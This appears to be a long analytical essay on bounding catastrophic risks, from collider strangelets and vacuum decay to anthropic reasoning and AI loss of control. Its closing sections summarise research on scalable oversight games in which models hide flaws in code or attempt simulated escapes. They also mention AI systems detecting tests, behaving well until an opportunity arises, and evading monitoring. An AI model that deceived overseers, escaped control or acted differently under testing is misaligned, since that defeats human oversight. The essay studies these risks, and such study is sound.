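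Kent included strangelets among these catastrophes because a strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby. But the stellar bound assumes that strangelets collapse into new stars along with the gas. If so, gas that formed stars later would have collected more strangelets, and a factor of the same form would return. In that case, the stars themselves give a far stronger limit than the Earth's formation date.

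Vacuum decay is different because a region that has decayed can never form a planet. In the revised version of their paper, posted on 21 December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom credit Kent and two others with spotting loopholes. They now use planets and old stars to limit local disasters, but still use the Earth's formation date to limit vacuum decay. They also report a point from the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé that strengthens the second limit. The longer the universe has existed, the more places there are from which a bubble could have reached us. If the decay rate per unit of volume is constant, the chance of survival would therefore fall as e^(−(*t*/*τ*)⁴), much more sharply than they had assumed.

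The limit depends on when habitable planets formed, and estimates of that have changed since 2005. According to *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, an early attempt, the average Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star is 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than ours. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) estimates that 80% of existing Earth-like planets formed before the solar system. Lapi and colleagues estimate that the number of such planets reached 1% of today's total about 0.9 billion years after the Big Bang, and 10% after about 3.3 billion years.

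The newer histories make little difference to the 99.9% limit on *τ*. A rough recalculation from the last two sources, assuming planets formed at a steady rate between these dates, raises it from 1.1 to about 1.25 billion years. The earliest planets may not have been habitable, since Barnes and colleagues find that young galaxies with rapid star formation are the most dangerous places for life. Leaving out every planet from the first 3.3 billion years lowers the limit to about 1.0 billion years.

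A deeper worry is that Tegmark and Bostrom's test counts a late formation date for the Earth against a hypothesis but ignores an early one. The 2015 paper also estimates that the Earth formed before 92% of the similar planets that will ever form. Barnes and colleagues cite an argument by Loeb and others that a typical observer would live ten trillion years after the Big Bang, near a small, dim star. If we should expect to be typical of all observers who will ever live, our early arrival is evidence that something cuts life short, which favours a small *τ*.

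### From natural catastrophes to accelerators

Tegmark and Bostrom then derived a limit on the risk from accelerators. They used the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If natural collisions trigger a disaster at most once in 10⁹ years, the annual risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹².

Kent replied that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the review supports a factor of only 10, which would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰. Physicists consider those assumptions unlikely, but claiming a limit of 10⁻¹² would require showing that the chance they are true is much smaller than 10⁻¹². Kent found no good argument for that.

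No single factor can be right, because the ratio of natural to artificial collisions depends on the kind of disaster. For strangelets, even a factor of 10 may be too high. On the review's most favourable assumptions, dangerous strangelets would come to rest on the Moon about 100 times as often as RHIC made them, but if only collisions at RHIC's energy count, RHIC would make them about 5,000 times as often as they came to rest there.

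For vacuum decay, 1,000 is far too low, because every collision in our past light cone counts. The limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold nuclei allowed one expected natural decay in the history of the universe. A mean time of 1.1 billion years allows about twelve, which raises the limit to roughly 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵ over RHIC's planned life. The selection effect therefore weakens Hut and Rees's argument very little. The figure of 10⁻¹² is much too cautious for vacuum decay, and the formation date does not support it for strangelets.

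### The anthropic shadow

All this assumes that survival evidence is biased. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the claim to disasters that might kill everyone but need not, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. They argued that people who estimate such risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate them, because nobody could observe the histories that contain a fatal event (the "shadow").

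Their argument uses a simple model, which Ćirković had also set out in 2007. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories with survivors, the proportion that contain a catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). Dividing the true chance *P* by this proportion gives the degree of overconfidence:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, survivors will find a catastrophe in only one period out of 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

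Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it reveals a bias. The formula starts from the true chance of catastrophe and gives the record that survivors should expect to find. Someone estimating a risk has to work in the other direction, from the record to the chance. They also know that humanity has survived, which is evidence that the chance is low.

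We can use the same numbers to see how the two effects cancel. Suppose there have been eleven periods, with one eruption and no extinction, and compare *P* = 1/2 with *P* = 1/11. Among histories with survivors, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if *P* is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if *P* is 1/11. Together, these two factors favour 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 70 to one. More generally, the chance of surviving *k* eruptions is *Q*ᵏ, which does not depend on *P*, so once we know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal tells us nothing more about how often they occur.

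Thomas argues that our inability to observe our own extinction should not change our estimate of the risk. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who studies the Earth from a Mars that faces no such danger. Jill could have seen the Earth's people die out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to the observed frequency. Jack can know everything she knows about the Earth's history, and the only difference is that he knows he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defended the simple use of past frequencies, though its author was less sure than Thomas.

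A common analogy for the selection effect is a fishing net with six-inch holes. A catch of large fish is no evidence about the small fish in the pond, because they would have slipped through the net. Thomas replies that the analogy works only if the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish, whereas our existence at this late date is much more likely if catastrophes are rare.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay. If we count the 13.7 billion years without a decay as evidence, the probability of lasting that long, e^(−13.7/*τ*), falls below 5% when *τ* is less than about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit at the same confidence level was 2.5 billion years, so the two limits differ by less than a factor of two.

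The gap is much wider when survival is our only evidence. Suppose we begin with even odds between a dangerous world, where *τ* is 1 billion years, and a safe one, where it is 100 billion. The chance that our planet survives for 4 billion years, as it has, is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, in the dangerous world and e^(−0.04), or 96%, in the safe one. If survival counts as evidence, the probability that we live in the dangerous world falls to about 2%; otherwise it stays at 50%.

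Thomas reaches the lower figure by treating our planet's survival like any other chance event. The self-indication assumption holds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. It gives the same figure, because the safe world would contain about 50 times as many inhabited planets of Earth's age.

The answer stays at 50% only if we reason as if we were random members of the observers who actually exist, assume there are enough planets for some to survive in either world, and compare ourselves only with observers whose planets have lasted as long as ours. Everyone in that group finds 4 billion years of safety, so finding it is no evidence either way. With only one planet, the answer would return to 2%, because the dangerous world would probably contain no observers. Including observers on planets that face no danger also moves the answer towards 2%, because survivors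 like us would then be a smaller share of the group in the dangerous world than in the safe one.

Thomas has the stronger case. The 50% answer depends on how many people exist elsewhere, which ordinary reasoning about chance does not require us to know. Still, a little doubt has a large effect. Someone who gives 10% weight to setting survival aside, and averages the two answers, gets a probability of about 7% for the dangerous world. The planet's continued survival can never bring that figure below 5%, but observations of other stars could still lower it.

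## What a bound can justify, and what carries over to AI

Even if the stellar bound is sound and RHIC's planned programme carried a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸, the risk may not have been low enough to justify running the machine. Kent proposed imagining that the true risk equals the bound and asking whether we would still go ahead. If we would not, the bound alone is not enough to justify the experiment, though it might still help in combination with other arguments.

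### Expected deaths

A one-in-50-million chance of death is negligible to one person. Kent compares it to an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in any given year. But a dangerous strangelet would kill everyone, so in a population of six billion, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths.

The most likely number of deaths is still zero, so Kent has to explain why the average matters. People generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and they regard the deaths of *N* people as at least *N* times as bad as one death. It follows that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would accept no more than ten deaths.

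On this measure, a risk is negligible only if its probability is well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the level that corresponds to one expected death. The Brookhaven review's lunar limits allow from about 0.1 expected deaths on its most favourable assumptions to 60,000 on its more cautious ones. RHIC also ran for longer than planned, and the population has grown. With a population of eight billion, the stellar bound for the actual programme allows about 1,000 expected deaths.

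Kent then looked at the risks that regulators accept elsewhere. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year for the people most exposed. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent assumed five, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk of killing everyone. The stellar bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times higher.

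Counting future lives makes the limit stricter still. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity lasts another billion years, the Earth's destruction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent finds some support for this in the Board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as people today. However, that rule concerns people who will exist, and it does not follow that preventing people from existing is a comparable loss. Kent accepts that it is hard to say who would bear such a loss.

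Even the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on counting everyone at risk. Johnson (2016) reports in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, though they sometimes tolerate one in 10,000. The stellar bound easily meets that standard, because no individual's risk exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁸. But a limit on individual risk alone would treat a threat to one village as seriously as a threat to the whole species, which is hard to defend.

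De Rújula told *New Scientist*, in a remark Kent cites, that it is "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent uses the result, 120 deaths, only to test whether the bound is reassuring enough by itself. The objection would be fair if anyone had offered that number as a forecast.

Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a more lenient standard, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the resulting risk of human extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. The stellar bound is close to the lower figure, so whether it meets this standard depends on how likely such an impact is to kill everyone. Kent doubts that the comparison is relevant, since an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself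 by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

The benefits of research are a better defence. Physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Kent accepts this but adds that benefits can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. The American judge Richard Posner, whose criticism Johnson describes, doubted that society gained enough from RHIC to justify even a slight risk of global catastrophe.

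### How the Brookhaven review changed its claims

In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the committee made strong claims for the cosmic-ray evidence. One of its lunar calculations implied a risk of up to one in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and the committee wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". It also described the stellar bound as 10⁸ times lower than safety required. But if the risk were 10⁸ times higher than that bound, the collider would probably destroy the Earth within five years.

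After Kent's criticism, the committee removed these reassurances and improved its lunar limits by a factor of ten. In the revised review, it declined to say what level of risk was acceptable and based its case on theory. Kent calls this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. Johnson added in 2016 that the laboratory had since upgraded the collider without a new safety assessment.

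Kent proposed that society agree on how much risk to accept before anyone plans a risky experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the outcome. Posner had noted that every member of the Brookhaven committee either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted its results for their own theoretical work. Johnson would let courts review such decisions, because an agency that runs an experiment is badly placed to judge its risks to the public.

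### When the argument may be wrong

A bound is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound.

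Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁸, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁸ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, which is about a hundred times the reported risk. Lowering the reported risk to 10⁻²⁰ would barely change this total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

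A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They also count about 30 steps in the derivation of the stellar bound, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument fails. High stakes do not prevent mistakes. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

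One mistake in the RHIC debate was the claim that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. Another was in Kent's paper, which doubled the risk implied by the review's most cautious lunar limit. Johnson repeated the figure. Years later he tried to derive the figure independently and could not, which led Kent to correct it in 2015.

The risk if the argument fails is harder to choose. Even if the stellar bound is wrong, a catastrophe would still require strangelets to exist and have a negative charge. If theory puts that risk below 10⁻⁵, the second term in the example falls below 10⁻⁸ and no longer dominates. But then most of the reassurance comes from theory, and the bound adds little.

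A second argument helps most if the reasons it could fail are unrelated to the reasons the first could fail. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Kent warns that the theoretical case and the astronomical bounds are not independent, since both depend on how strangelets behave. Ord and colleagues consider the LHC black hole analysis a better example, because its evidence from white dwarfs is needed only if black holes do not evaporate as theory predicts.

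Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They had seen no substantive argument for a figure that low. They suggested that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tried to show that the danger was real, with each criticising the other's work.

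Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that can't be proven safe. No one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but they say that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A new kind of collision is different because physicists can describe how it might cause a disaster.

### What the stellar method needs

To use the stellar bound's method for another technology, we need a natural counterpart that occurs more often than the artificial process, and good reason to think that the two work alike. We must also be able to see, from a distance, any objects the natural process destroys, and their fate must be independent of ours.

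Artificial intelligence has no such natural counterpart, because no natural process trains software on human writing and gives it access to computers. The evolution of human intelligence is perhaps the closest case, but it happened only once and differs from AI training in almost every detail.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit of one catastrophe per billion years does not generally apply to disasters that need technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Their list of catastrophes does include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race", which is consistent because robots from another civilisation could arrive whatever humans did, making them an exogenous catastrophe.

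A limit on how often such robots arrive would reveal little about how dangerous human-built AI is. No robots will come if there are no other civilisations within reach, however dangerous AI is. Even if there are some, their machines might destroy them without leaving their planet, and we would not see it. To infer a limit on our risk from the absence of hostile robots, we would need to know how many civilisations build advanced AI, how often they lose control of it and how often it then spreads through space.

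### From weaker models to stronger ones

AI models have no natural counterpart, so the most obvious evidence about a new model is how earlier ones behaved. Relying on that evidence resembles inferring RHIC's safety from earlier accelerators, though this is only an analogy. NA50's uneventful record was weak evidence because its collisions had less energy and there were too few of them. If 30 AI models had been released without disaster, and each release were an equal and independent trial, we could rule out only a risk above about 10% per release. A stronger model is not an equal trial, since it may be able to do things that earlier models could not.

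Delayed effects weaken both inferences. Johnson quotes Brookhaven physicists who said in 2014 that RHIC's programme was safe because its collisions had caused "no issue". But a slow-growing strangelet could go unnoticed inside the Earth for years. Similarly, an AI system might behave well for a long time, then do something harmful when an opportunity arises or its circumstances change.

The two cases differ in other ways. Physicists could say exactly how RHIC's collisions differed from NA50's, and they had at least rough models of how those differences would affect strangelet production. We have no comparable theory of how greater ability affects an AI system's behaviour. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested, which has no parallel in collider experiments. On the other hand, people can survive small AI failures and learn from them, whereas a dangerous strangelet would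 come without any such warning.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how control changes as models improve. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and a second model looks for it. They rated the models the way chess players are rated and fitted lines showing how skill at each game changes with general ability.

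They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 rating points stronger than its supervisor, even with models of intermediate strength helping. The success rate ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in a debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. These figures are estimates, not bounds, and they assume that the fitted lines continue. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping.

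### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic tests will eventually let them estimate what they call the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the wartime atomic bomb project, who supposedly approved the first nuclear test after learning that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 × 10⁻⁵. Engels's co-authors include the physicist Max Tegmark, who was Bostrom's co-author in 2005.

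This story is a poor model for a safety calculation. Kent traces it to a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck and gives the figure as three in a million, a tenth of the one in Engels and colleagues' paper. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the tests if the risk had been any higher, but the calculations put it slightly lower. The scientific report on the question argued that it was not reasonable to expect a runaway reaction, and it gave no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent that the number was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

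Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck. Either way, nobody has found a calculation behind the number.

Current figures for AI are also mostly personal judgements. Engels and colleagues report that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control was the default outcome of superintelligence, that Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. These estimates do not all refer to the same outcome, because humans could lose control of AI without going extinct.

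The chance that an argument is wrong matters less for estimates this high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error barely changes an estimated risk of 10%, but it could raise an estimate of one in a billion many times over. Anyone who calls the danger negligible therefore needs a much more reliable argument than someone who calls it substantial.

Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk accumulates if developers repeatedly create systems that might escape. With a 1% chance of permanently losing control each year, the chance of still having control would fall to about half after 69 years.

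### Whether to require a number

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the precautions they plan to take as their models become more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that these frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. A numerical threshold is not necessarily a bound on risk. For example, a test score can trigger extra safeguards without measuring how likely those safeguards are to fail.

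Kent's wish for assessors with no stake is hard to satisfy here. The companies benefit from releasing their models, while Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. One of these members, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is below one in 100 million. According to Euronews (2025), he says they instead admit to risks as high as one in three and can "neither justify nor improve those numbers".

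Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Price suggests a very rough upper limit for AI that threatens the species: the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. Price's limit and Russell's are both much more lenient than Kent's. If losing control killed all eight billion people, Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year and would be ten million times higher than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Current estimates of the risk from AI are so far above all these limits that the choice between them hardly matters. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers could refuse this offer without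 first settling on an exact limit for acceptable risk.

The case against requiring a number is that people may trust it more than they should. Anyone can assign a 1% probability to a far-fetched disaster, and if the stakes are high enough, even that unsupported figure will make action seem necessary. Developers could just as easily produce a reassuringly small number. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

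Price replies that important decisions often depend on imprecise probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. These are good reasons to ask for estimates, but not to treat them as bounds. It would be useful to require developers to publish the reasoning behind their estimates as well as the estimates, so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking such reasoning against the record of smaller accidents, when the method also predicts how often those should happen. For AI, that record could include cases of systems evading monitoring or acting without permission. A method that failed this test would deserve little trust, and even one that passed might be wrong about much more capable systems.
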